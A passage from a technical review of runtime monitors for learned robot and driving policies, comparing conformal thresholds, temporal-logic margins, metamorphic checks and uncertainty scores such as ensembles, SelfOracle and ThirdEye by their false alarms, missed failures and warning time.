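*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the exact guarantee. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the probability of a false alarm at any point during the run is at most the chosen tolerance. The guarantee also holds under a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally probable.

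The guarantee does not limit missed failures. With a false-alarm target of 10%, a monitor that flagged about 10% of runs at random would satisfy it but catch only about 10% of failures. In Römer and colleagues' simulated block-pushing task, where conditions matched the calibration runs, a monitor using velocity-field disagreement raised false alarms in 11% of successful runs, close to its 10% target, but caught only 38% of failures.

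Engineers could bound missed failures in the same way if they had enough failed runs. With 19 failed runs, a threshold at the second-lowest of their maximum scores would miss at most 10% of similar failures. But failures on a real robot are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and the next failure may be of a new kind. If the scores of successful and failed runs overlap, a single threshold may not satisfy both bounds.

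The guarantee also does not limit the share of alarms that are false. At a tolerance of 10%, a robot that packs 200 boxes a day without failing could raise an average of 20 alarms a day, all of them false.

The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several causes, including changes in the environment or in how operators behave, worn hardware and drifting sensors. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of monitors for VLAs, notes that engineers have no runs of a new task when they set the threshold, so the guarantee does not cover tasks the robot has never tried. Updating the network can also change the scores, so engineers have to set the threshold again.

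Römer and colleagues' results indicate how large the effect can be. The researchers set thresholds using ordinary simulated household tasks, then changed the camera position, lighting, background or layout, added sensor noise, or started the robot in a different position. The table shows the average results for the five methods they compared.

| Method | False alarms, same conditions (block pushing) | False alarms, changed conditions (household tasks) | Failures caught, changed conditions |
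|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 11% | 34% | 92% |
| Spread of one policy's movements | 14% | 25% | 75% |
| Consistency of successive movements | 3% | 25% | 65% |
| Novelty, likelihood-based | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| Novelty, random network distillation | 14% | 65% | 99% |

The two false-alarm columns come from different tasks, so conditions may not explain the whole difference. Still, all five methods far exceeded the 10% target, and the two novelty scores were worst affected.

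Engineers can allow for some change in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes widening the limits to cover every distribution within a set distance of the calibration data. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate keeps the actual rate within 10%. With 19 calibration runs, that threshold is the highest of the runs' maximum scores instead of the second highest. But engineers have to know the size of the change before it happens.

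Conformal prediction can limit errors instead of false alarms. Boursinos and Koutsoukos applied it to a network that recognises traffic signs. For each possible label, their monitor calculates the share of calibration images that fitted their own labels no better than the new image fits that label. It discards labels whose share is below a limit such as 5%. If one label remains, the monitor accepts it, and if several remain, it raises an alarm. If none remain, the image may be unlike anything in the training data.

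The correct label is then missing for at most about 5% of images, as long as new images resemble the old ones. That limit applies to all images together, so if only half of them are left with a single label, up to 10% of those accepted labels could be wrong.

### Conformal monitors against learned Markov models

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compared a conformal monitor with monitors that use a learned model of the whole system. The test cases included a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway while vehicles cross it, and a robot that has to avoid another robot. The monitor receives only noisy observations and must estimate the probability of a collision within a set number of steps.

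The learned model is a hidden Markov model, which consists of the states the system can be in, the probability of moving from each state to every other, and the probability of each observation in each state. From the observations so far, the monitor calculates which states are likely and how often they lead to a collision. This monitor's model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the range is wide where there are few data. If a vehicle's chance of turning onto the runway could be anywhere from 3 to 25%, the monitor uses whichever value in the range makes a collision most likely.

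The conformal monitor used a neural network to estimate the risk and conformal prediction to check the estimates. Skurka and colleagues report that it "severely" underperformed in accuracy. They attribute this to its assumption of deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same state always leads to the same future, but the vehicles and robots in their test cases move partly at random. A simple regression, which also learned directly from the data without a model of the system, was inaccurate too.

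We can conclude little from this result about the thresholds described above. The conformal monitor in the comparison had to predict collisions, which is a different task from limiting false alarms on successful runs, and it may have performed poorly because of the neural network's risk estimates. The Markov models also had an advantage, because the researchers told the learning program which variables described the system and which transitions were physically possible.

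The ranges made the Markov monitors more cautious. In one of the robot tests, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the model with ranges hardly ever did. Using ranges also took more computing time. In another robot test, each estimate took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 for the conformal monitor.

The method has so far worked only on small systems. In the two largest test cases, with about 10,800 and 21,500 states, every monitor's estimates were far from the correct risk, and one version did not finish within 12 hours. A camera image can take far more forms than that, so to use such a model for the lane-keeping car, engineers would first have to reduce the car's situation to a few quantities, such as its distance from the lane centre, its heading and the curve of the road ahead.

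## Assertions that measure how near a violation is

A pass-or-fail check on the lane limit gives the same result for a car in the middle of its lane as for one about to cross the line. But the program already computes the car's distance from the centre to compare it with the limit. If it reports that distance along with the result, the assertion also shows how close the car is to the limit.

The severity scores of Kang and colleagues, such as the number of lidar boxes without a matching camera box, are a simple example. Their software uses only the order of the scores, so a score of three need not mean three times the risk. It uses that order to choose which flagged frames people should label, and this cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with choosing frames by the network's uncertainty.

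Severity scores of this kind give little early warning because they stay at zero until something is already wrong. For example, the count of mismatches is zero whether two boxes match perfectly or barely touch.

### Margins in signal temporal logic

A margin is graded on both sides of the limit. For the lane-keeping car, with d as its distance from the lane centre in metres, it is

margin = 1.5 − |d|

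A positive margin means that the car is keeping the rule, and a negative one that it has broken it. (Sharifi and colleagues use the opposite sign.) Here is a car drifting outwards:

| Reading | Distance from lane centre | Pass or fail | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | Pass | 1.3 m |
| 2 | 0.6 m | Pass | 0.9 m |
| 3 | 1.1 m | Pass | 0.4 m |
| 4 | 1.4 m | Pass | 0.1 m |

The check passes every time, while the margin loses more than nine tenths of its value.

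Signal temporal logic extends this to more complicated rules. It is a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed, and it gives every formula a margin as well as a true-or-false result. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets out the standard rules for calculating the margin, and the table applies these rules to the drifting car.

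| Rule | Its margin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not A | Minus the margin of A | "Not within 1.5 m of the centre", at reading 3: −0.4 |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins | Lane margin 0.4, and a gap to the next car that is 6 m longer than required: 0.4 |
| always A | The smallest margin of A over the period | "Always within 1.5 m", over all four readings: 0.1 |
| eventually A | The largest margin of A over the period | "At some point within 0.5 m", over all four readings: 0.3 |

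"Always" is an "and" over many moments in time, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. The rules can also be nested. Suppose a car that strays more than 1.25 metres from the centre must, within five seconds, begin a five-second stretch inside that limit. The program finds the smallest margin within each possible stretch, then takes the largest of these. If the car's greatest distance from the centre during its best stretch is 1 metre, the margin is 0.25 metres.

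Measuring how near a violation is takes little computation. For a rule of the form "eventually A, and from then on eventually B", *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows that a monitor has to store only two numbers, however long the run lasts. *RTAMT* (2020) presents a tool that builds such monitors automatically from formulas.

Engineers still have to choose the scales. The rule for "and" takes the smaller number even if one margin is 0.4 metres and the other is 3 miles per hour, and the logic doesn't determine which is closer to danger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the whole run, so if the drifting car returned to the lane centre after the fourth reading, its margin would remain 0.1. An alarm therefore needs a rule that covers only the last few seconds.

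### Requirements on how outputs change

Computing the lane margin requires a position measured independently of the camera network. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by defining requirements on the network's outputs alone. Its monitor, MarMot, turns the input-altering checks mentioned earlier into a score based on the difference between the steering angles for the original and altered images. Such checks use what software testers call a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should relate when the input changes.

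MarMot has five of them. Darkening the image, changing its contrast, adding noise or blurring it slightly should leave the steering angle about the same. Mirroring the image should reverse the angle. The score is the size of the disagreement, which for mirroring is

score = |−a − aₘ|

where a is the angle for the original image and aₘ the angle for its mirror image. If the network steers 4 degrees right on the original but only 1 degree left on the mirror image, the score is 3. MarMot smooths the scores over ten images and raises an alarm when the result is more than 10% above the highest value from seven normal laps.

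The physical test vehicle was a small rover that drives at up to 0.4 metres per second along a road marked with coloured tape. The researchers made it leave the road on two circuits in three ways. They applied digital filters such as fog or blur to the images, disturbed the scene physically, for example by covering a line or shining a flashlight, or used networks they had deliberately trained badly. They then ran every monitor on the recordings. Each cell gives the results for the two circuits, and the last column covers badly trained networks that still completed their laps.

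| Monitor | Failures caught: filters | Failures caught: physical disturbances | Failures caught: faulty networks | False alarms: faulty networks that stayed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirroring | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 23% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% | 43%, 13% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% | 0%, 0% |
| SelfOracle, best version | 17%, 27% | 18%, 11% | 12%, 9% | 1%, 16% |

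All four monitors produce graded scores, and the researchers set every threshold by the same rule, so the comparison tests the source of the score rather than its form. On the rover, a monitor based on a written requirement caught more failures than the uncertainty estimates did. Ayerdi and colleagues call their own score an estimate of uncertainty, but it measures how badly the network violates a written condition.

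MarMot leads partly because it reacts to anything unusual, whether or not it is harmful. Mirroring perfectly separated the faulty networks that left the road from those that stayed on it, with an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, of 1.0 on both circuits, compared with 0.61 and 0.66 for the ensemble. For physical disturbances, mirroring was close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.55, though each circuit had only nine harmful and nine harmless recordings.

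The results in simulation were more mixed, and mirroring, which the rover results favored, was not the best choice. When DAVE-2 drove in rain, fog, snow and darkness, mirroring caught 54% of 65 departures from the road, while one version of SelfOracle caught all of them with slightly fewer false alarms. With faulty networks, the contrast relation caught 88% of 180 departures and mirroring caught 43%.

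Ayerdi and colleagues also tested how early the monitors could warn that the rover would leave the road. With faulty networks, MarMot did almost as well when an alarm had to come four seconds before the departure. With filtered images, all monitors did much worse if the alarm had to come even one or two seconds before. But the faulty networks had their faults from the first image and took an average of about 40 seconds to leave the road on one circuit and 20 on the other, whereas the monitors had only about seven and five seconds with the filters. An early alarm may therefore have identified a bad network without predicting when it would fail.

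On the rover's own computer, every relation except added noise finished within the 0.1 seconds between images. Monte Carlo dropout with 16 runs took 0.175 seconds.

### Forecasting the margin

Suppose the four readings of the drifting car were one second apart. If the car keeps moving outwards at 0.3 metres per second, it crosses the limit a third of a second after the last reading. An alarm that sounds when the margin falls below 0.5 metres would sound at the third reading, 1.3 seconds before the violation. To give three seconds' warning, it would have to sound when the car was only about 0.3 metres from the centre, and cars routinely drift that far. A longer warning therefore requires forecasting the margin.

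Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, make such a forecast in three steps:

1. A neural network trained on past runs predicts the car's future positions from its positions so far.
2. A program computes the margin of the predicted path.
3. It subtracts an allowance for forecasting errors, which conformal prediction sets from other past runs. If the result is still positive, the car will keep the rule with a probability of at least 95%.

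The researchers set the allowance by measuring how much the forecast overestimated the true margin in each of 200 runs and taking the 191st smallest value. If that value were 0.3 metres, the car would count as safe with a forecast margin of 0.5 metres but not with one of 0.2 metres.

They tested this on two neural lane-keeping controllers in a long left turn in the CARLA driving simulator, with a limit of 2.25 metres. The allowance was large enough in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller, as intended. Across all 200 runs, the monitor cleared only one that broke the rule. These counts do not include false alarms, which are safe runs that the monitor failed to clear.

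The network predicts positions rather than margins, so engineers can change the rule without retraining the network. Lindemann and colleagues also describe a variant that sets a separate allowance for each future moment, which helps identify the part of a rule at risk of being violated. This variant needs far more data because it divides the 5% tolerance equally among the moments. With 200 moments, it requires at least 3,999 past runs. The researchers had enough runs (5,680) for a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, but not for the car. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) develops versions of both methods for conditions that differ from those in the past runs.

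Sharifi and colleagues forecast the margin itself from its recent values, the learned component's recent outputs and a description of the conditions, such as the weather or the time of day. Their forecaster doesn't use the component's internals or training data. It predicts a range of possible margins for each of the next few seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if the margin is forecast to reach zero at any point. The monitor can use either the median forecast or a pessimistic one that leaves only a 0.5% chance of a worse outcome.

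One test system was a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera network, and the other was DAVE-2 in its usual simulator. The table gives results for the best of four forecasters, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, when predicting three seconds ahead.

| Requirement | Median forecast: precision, recall | Pessimistic forecast: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 99%, 99% | 92%, 100% |
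| Aircraft heading within 5° of the centreline | 80%, 62% | 31%, 93% |
| Car within 5 m of the track centre | 88%, 63% | 61%, 99% |

The figures for the aircraft's position make the method look better than it is. In many runs, the aircraft was already breaking the rule because it followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. The test then counted a prediction as successful if it said the aircraft would still be breaking the rule three seconds later. A monitor that assumed the present margin would persist might also have scored well, but the comparison did not include one. The forecasters had also trained on the earlier part of the same runs, so the figures do not measure performance on entirely new runs.

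Switching from the median to the pessimistic forecast raised recall for the car from 63% to 99%. The method therefore depends heavily on an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty, although it needs no such estimate for the steering network.

The best forecaster took about 2 milliseconds per forecast on a data-centre graphics chip and used at most about 700 megabytes of memory. Most of the effort goes into collecting runs that include violations beforehand. Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 aircraft taxi runs of about 200 seconds each. For the car they had only 175 episodes, averaging 17.5 seconds, which was too little data to test longer horizons. For the aircraft, forecasts 12 seconds ahead were generally less accurate than forecasts 3 seconds ahead.

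### Predicting safety from camera images

Sharifi and colleagues assume that the vehicle can measure its margin during operation. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) drop this assumption in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* Their monitor uses recent camera images and the controller's commands to predict the probability that the vehicle will be safe a set number of frames later. Only the training data need labels showing which moments were safe.

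The simplest version is a network that maps images directly to a safety verdict. A more elaborate version compresses each image into a short code, forecasts the codes of future images and then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. The table gives results for an elaborate version on a simulated racing car, which had to stay on the track, and a small physical car, which had to stay in the right-hand lane.

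| Vehicle | Frames ahead | F1 score | Unsafe moments predicted to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60 | 0.95 | 18% |
| Simulated | 120 | 0.89 | 27% |
| Simulated | 180 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Physical | 30 | 0.88 | 32% |
| Physical | 60 | 0.84 | 35% |
| Physical | 90 | 0.77 | 42% |

The last column is the one that matters for an alarm, because the F1 score treats "safe" as the class to detect and can be high even when the monitor misses a third of the dangers. Mao and colleagues conclude that forecasting first works better over long horizons. That was true of the simulated car, but on the physical car the simplest version had nearly the same F1 scores.

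After calibration, the probabilities were more reliable than the verdicts. For the simplest version, predicting 90 frames ahead on the physical car, calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual safety from 28 percentage points to 7. The method also puts an interval around each probability, on average 9 points either way for the simulated car and 6 for the physical one. The guarantee behind these intervals applies to the average of a group of similar predictions, so a single prediction of "80% safe" could still be far off. The method was poor at predicting the time until the first violation, which would be the most useful output for choosing a fallback.

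Forecast images are also distorted, which can cause errors in the network that classifies them. For the simulated car, this network misclassified 53% of unsafe scenes as safe on a set of badly distorted forecasts, compared with 0.4% on normal images. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the network during operation so that it gave the same confident classification for several altered copies of an image. The method resembles MarMot, but uses disagreement between the copies to correct the network instead of raising an alarm.

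For the physical car, people labelled more than 10,000 images, which took five to ten hours. The simulated car needed no manual labels but used 240,000 training samples. Mao and colleagues report no computing time per prediction, so it is unclear how much of the warning time the calculation would take.

### When there is no margin to forecast

These experiments show that a monitor can warn of a failure without estimating how unsure the learned component is. For a gradual failure like lane drift, the monitor needs a margin that shrinks before the violation, and usually a model of how that margin will change. Mao and colleagues replace the measured margin with labelled images, but the danger must then be visible to the camera. They give the example of an aircraft whose safety depends on stresses inside its structure, which a camera would not show.

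A measurement can be too coarse to help. Ordinary satellite positioning is often off by a few metres, more than the 1.5-metre limit in the lane example. A margin computed from the learned component's output also shares that component's errors, as the overtaking checks on real video did.

Some requirements have no useful scale for how near a violation is. A robot arm told to pick up the red cup either reaches for the right cup or doesn't, and when it is halfway to the blue one, no sensor can measure how close it is to a violation. An engineer could define the margin as the distance from the gripper to the red cup, but a program would first have to recognise the red cup, which may be what the robot's network got wrong.

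In other cases the margin exists but provides no early warning. An object can slip from a gripper within a fraction of a second, and another driver can swerve without any sign in the car's earlier positions. A forecaster trained on past runs also tends to predict that a new kind of failure will develop like an old one, or not at all. To detect such failures early, a monitor needs another signal, such as the network's internals or the unfamiliarity of its input.

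## Early warning from uncertainty in simulated driving

When snow starts to cover the road, a lane-keeping car's camera images change, even though the car may still be in the middle of its lane. Several research groups have used a driving simulator to test whether a score based on the images or the steering network rises early enough to prevent a failure.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the failure. If the monitor raises its first alarm 55.5 seconds into a drive and the car leaves the road at 60 seconds, the lead time is 4.5 seconds. Measuring it requires fixed rules for marking both moments. The failure is easy to mark in a simulator, which can record when the car touches anything other than the road. Marking the alarm requires a threshold, because a graph of uncertainty rising before a crash doesn't show when an alarm would have been raised. The graph's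 highest point can't serve as the alarm, because nobody can tell that the score has peaked until it falls.

Lead time also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that sounded constantly would have the longest possible lead time. If the score jumps with the first snow and stays high, and the car leaves the road a minute later, the lead time is a full minute, but the score gave no indication of when the car would leave the road. Most of the driving studies therefore test whether the score was above the threshold during a particular second, or a particular few seconds, before the failure.

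Uncertainty could give an earlier warning than a margin based on the car's distance from the lane centre. When snow falls, the images stop resembling the training data, and the outputs of networks trained on that data begin to diverge. The steering then gets worse, and the car drifts only after that. An uncertainty score computed from the image can react near the start of this sequence.

That head start may disappear if the weather is fine and the fault lies in the steering network. A novelty score may then rise only once bad steering has taken the car to the edge of the road, when the margin has also shrunk. An uncertainty estimate could still give an earlier warning, but only if it measured the faulty network's own uncertainty.

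### Mutual information before a crash

In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues let a neural network steer a simulated car at about 15 mph and recorded the network's uncertainty until the car crashed, which happened up to once per lap. The network chose among 200 steering classes, and the researchers estimated its uncertainty by running each image through it 128 times with dropout.

The researchers first checked 200 single images. On each, they drew a straight line from the car in the direction of the predicted angle, about as long as three seconds of travel, and labelled the angle unsafe if the line left the road. Mutual information, which measures how much the dropout passes disagree, separated unsafe from safe angles with an AUROC of 0.77. The variance of a second network, which output a single angle, reached only 0.64.

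They then looked at the seconds before each crash. For the first five crashes, they reported when mutual information first passed the threshold and when it reached its clearest peak.

| Crash | First above the threshold | Clearest peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before |
| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before |
| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before |

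Of the intervals compared, three seconds worked best. Mutual information was above the chosen threshold three seconds before 73% of crashes, but also three seconds before 28% of ordinary moments. At one reading a second, about 1,000 readings would exceed the threshold in an hour of normal driving.

Such a high rate makes the first column of the table hard to interpret. If readings a second apart were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of any seven was above the threshold, whether or not a crash followed. The real probability is lower because neighbouring images are similar, but a first crossing seven seconds before a crash may still be unrelated to it. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same crashes on which they reported the 73%.

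### Novelty in worsening weather

Stocco and colleagues included lead time in their evaluation of SelfOracle, which scores how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image. They divided the recording around each failure (a crash or a departure from the road) into three parts.

| Part of the recording | Length | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection window | 30 images, about 3 s | An alarm here counts as a correct prediction. |
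| Reaction period, up to the failure | 50 images, over 4 s | An alarm here comes too late, because the fallback needs this time. |
| Recovery period, after the failure | 60 images, over 5 s | The test ignores it, so that the car can get back on the road. |

The standard is demanding because an alarm three seconds before the failure doesn't count. The test ran three steering networks on three tracks in eight conditions, from sunshine to snow at night, for a total of 72 simulations. The best version of SelfOracle used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a range of possible codes instead of a single one. It predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) with the threshold set for 5% false alarms in nominal conditions, and 294 (56%) with the threshold set for 1%.

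At the 5% setting, it also raised 1,027 false alarms in bad weather that the car was handling safely, so only 28% of its alarms there were correct. Another method, DeepRoad, which compares features of each image with those of the training images, predicted 33% of the failures at a similar false-alarm rate.

SelfOracle did nearly as well when the alarm had to come earlier, up to about six seconds before the failure. Stocco and colleagues had not expected this, and they warn that the design of the test may partly explain it. The simulator gradually raised and lowered the intensity of the rain, fog or snow over a 60-second cycle, so the weather six seconds before a failure was already almost as bad as at the failure. The six-second warning may reflect how fast the simulated weather changed more than how well the monitor works, and a car that drove into a sudden bank of fog might get much less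 warning.

SelfOracle scores the raw image. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, introduced SelfChecker, a monitor that measures novelty inside the steering network instead. It estimates for each layer how common similar internal values were during training, and raises an alarm when too many of the layers it uses have unusual values. They tested it on data released by the SelfOracle researchers. With the DAVE-2 steering network, SelfChecker flagged 201 of 203 anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 9.4%, while SelfOracle flagged 156 with a rate of 7.3%. With another network, Chauffeur, SelfChecker flagged 93% of anomalies and SelfOracle 81%, both with false-alarm rates just under 5%.

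The network's internal values thus provided useful information that the pixels alone did not. The comparison did not measure how early the alarms came. Each check covered 32 images, roughly three seconds of driving, and took about 68 milliseconds for DAVE-2.

### Attention maps

A score from inside the network should help most when the network itself is faulty. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ThirdEye* with attention maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. To reduce noise, their program averages the maps from 20 randomly disturbed versions of the image. In one example, the high values lie along the lane edges during normal driving and spread into the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road.

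The monitor, also called ThirdEye, reduces each map to a number. One of its two best versions measures how much the map changes from one image to the next. The other uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal maps.

The researchers assembled three sets of simulated laps, which later work reused.

| Set | Laps | Source of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 21 | Darkness, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these, from the SelfOracle test |
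| Moderate weather | 30 | Rain, snow or fog at ten intensities, without the changes in light |
| Faulty networks | 20 | Deliberate faults in the steering network, such as wrongly labelled training images, on a sunny track |

The laps contained 349 failures, about two thirds of them from faulty networks. The researchers checked whether the monitor raised an alarm in one-second windows placed one, two and three seconds before each failure. The version that tracks changes in the map caught 100% of failures at one second, 99% at two and 98% at three, with a precision of about 44%. Its F3 score averaged 0.85, compared with 0.57 for SelfOracle.

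One failure shows the difference between the two methods. On a sunny day, a faulty network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle's score passed its threshold only after the car had left the road, because the images had looked normal until then.

SelfOracle's average of 0.57 may be too low, however. Stocco and colleagues list its F3 score in extreme weather as 0.33, but their listed precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of 0.68. The difference may come from how they averaged over weather conditions. Using 0.68 for extreme weather would raise SelfOracle's overall average to about 0.69, still well below ThirdEye's.

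### Ensembles, dropout and the older monitors compared

Grewal and colleagues used the same three sets of laps to compare uncertainty estimates with both older monitors. Their data contained 265 failures and about 381,000 images. They tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles, and reported the three best of each. The table gives the F3 score for alarms in windows one, two and three seconds before the failure, averaged over the three sets. It includes only the best dropout configuration; the other two reported configurations averaged 0.73 and 0.74.

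| Monitor | 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| SelfOracle | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ThirdEye | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The ensembles clearly did best. Dropout, the other uncertainty estimate, was not significantly better than SelfOracle's novelty score, so the advantage was specific to ensembles.

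All the monitors were less accurate with three seconds of warning, the amount that earlier work in this simulator judged sufficient at 30 mph. Their results at three seconds vary widely between the sets.

| Monitor | Extreme weather: precision, recall | Moderate weather: precision, recall | Faulty networks: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100%, 100% | 72%, 70% | 94%, 81% |
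| Ensemble of 10 | 43%, 100% | 89%, 79% | 100%, 87% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 43%, 100% | 72%, 70% | 100%, 81% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 23%, 96% | 21%, 63% | 60%, 88% |
| SelfOracle | 70%, 89% | 33%, 62% | 56%, 41% |
| ThirdEye | 19%, 93% | 10%, 62% | 41%, 91% |

In moderate weather, the ensembles of 5 and 50 missed almost no failures at one or two seconds, but three in ten at three seconds. In extreme weather, all the ensembles caught every failure at every distance, probably because the networks disagreed throughout much of the lap, not just before the car left the road. The ensembles of 5 and 10 averaged only 42% precision over the three distances in extreme weather, so more than half of their alarms were false. SelfOracle averaged 72%.

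An ensemble of 50 networks removed those false alarms and still took less than 20 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle in the same test. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles, or at least a quarter of a second, which is longer than the interval between two camera images. The 50 networks used 1.37 gigabytes of memory, dropout 0.6, ThirdEye 7.3 and SelfOracle 27.6. SelfOracle's resource use probably depends heavily on the implementation and hardware, since the 2020 test measured about 3 milliseconds per image for its autoencoders.

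### How much the comparison proves

ThirdEye scored higher than SelfOracle in the 2022 study (0.85 to 0.57) but lower in the 2024 study (0.66 to 0.75), although the laps came from the same sets. Grewal and colleagues attribute the reversal to window length. The 2022 study used 15 images for every window, but the computers that recorded the laps ran at different frame rates, so 15 images did not always cover one second. The 2024 study also used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle. If such choices can reverse a ranking, small differences between monitors are weak evidence that one is better.

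The results for each monitor also use the threshold that worked best on the test data, which was 0.1% for the ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. An engineer who must set the threshold before any failure occurs should expect somewhat worse results. This probably matters less for the ensembles, which performed well at all five settings, than for dropout, which got worse at the strict ones.

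The precision figures are harder to assess because Grewal and colleagues write in one place that they counted false alarms on sunny laps with a fault-free network, and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If they used only sunny laps, a monitor could raise an alarm throughout a snowy lap, even where the car drove safely, and still have a precision of 100%. In the 2020 test of SelfOracle, which counted alarms during safe driving in bad weather as false, the best version had a precision of 28%.

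The biggest limitation is that the researchers did not measure the uncertainty of the networks that were driving. They took recordings of laps driven by earlier DAVE-2 networks and calculated the uncertainty with ensembles of new networks trained for the purpose. They kept only networks that could drive several laps in good conditions without leaving the road.

In the tests of faulty networks, a faulty network steered the car while a set of sound networks processed the images, so disagreement among the sound networks can't have measured how unsure the faulty one was. The disagreement probably rose because bad steering had taken the car to unusual positions on the road, which would make it a novelty score in practice. A margin computed from the car's position might have given the warning just as early. In bad weather, estimating uncertainty with separate networks may not matter much, because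 networks with the same design and similar training data probably have trouble with the same snow.

In the 2022 study, ThirdEye did use the driving network, taking its attention maps for this set from the 20 faulty networks themselves. That may be why it caught more of these failures at three seconds than the ensembles did, although with far more false alarms. Michelmore and colleagues also took the uncertainty from the driving network, but their result was much weaker than the ensembles'.

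If a real car used an ensemble, the average of the networks' outputs would normally steer it. The car would then take a different path and might fail in different places or not at all. Recordings cannot show this, so testing it would require letting the ensemble drive until it fails. The existing results also come from one simulator and one network design.

### No assertion among the rivals

Grewal and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates with two other learned scores, but not with any monitor based on a written condition. Their study therefore can't show whether uncertainty warns earlier than assertions do. They didn't test even the simplest assertion, an alarm that goes off when the car is more than a set distance from the lane centre.

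The closest available figures come from Sharifi and colleagues' margin forecasts for DAVE-2 in the same simulator. Three seconds ahead, their precision and recall give an F3 score of 0.93 for the pessimistic forecast and 0.65 for the median one. The ensembles scored between 0.80 and 0.85, also three seconds ahead.

These numbers are not enough to rank the ensembles against the forecaster from Sharifi and colleagues, who used different drives and a different definition of failure. Their forecaster also had the advantages of a measured position and training on parts of the test drives. Still, the numbers make it doubtful that ensembles would beat a good margin forecast by as much as they beat SelfOracle. A fair test would run both methods on the same drives, set thresholds in advance, and count false alarms in both good and bad weather.

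### City traffic and newer driving models

The simulator's track has no traffic. In a city, a crash often depends on what another driver does, and a junction can look ordinary two seconds before a collision, with little in the scene to raise a novelty score.

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared the two kinds of signal in CARLA, a simulator with city traffic. Their tool, Foresee, uses the vehicles' positions, speeds and turning rates to find near misses in recordings of accident-free drives. It then replays a short stretch around each near miss with a small change, such as substituting a faster vehicle, to see whether a collision results. This exposed 38% more failures than the same kind of search guided by SelfOracle's score.

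Foresee is a testing tool that works on completed recordings, so it can look up where the other vehicles went, which no monitor on the road could do. The result indicates that positions and speeds are better than image novelty for finding dangerous moments in traffic, but it does not show how early a live monitor could find them.

A live monitor has to predict those movements. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tests a language model that forecasts how a traffic scene will develop, including what another self-driving vehicle will do. On a simulated roundabout, the forecasts missed 7.5% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 1.1% of safe ones. A simple forecast that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction missed 29% and raised false alarms for 13%. Two seconds ahead, the language model's median position error was 7 centimetres for the car itself and, when the model was given the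 other vehicle's actual action, 18 centimetres for that vehicle. The model predicted that action correctly only three times in four. This method forecasts danger directly and does not measure the driving network's uncertainty.

The newest driving models can also fail in ways that might not register as unfamiliar. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines VLAs that produce reasoning as well as a path, using 24 reconstructed scenes, each run once with an obstacle ahead and once without. The obstacle raised the rate of front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model drove cleanly without the obstacle, 13 ended in a collision when the obstacle was present.

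A stopped car in the lane is a common sight, so a score for unfamiliar images may stay low until the impact if the model detects the car, as the title suggests, and still plans a path through it. The novelty score that Yu and colleagues adapted for another VLA performed poorly, which is consistent with this, though the test was weak. An ensemble might do better, but training several copies of a model this size takes far more compute than training 50 copies of DAVE-2.

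### Real vehicles

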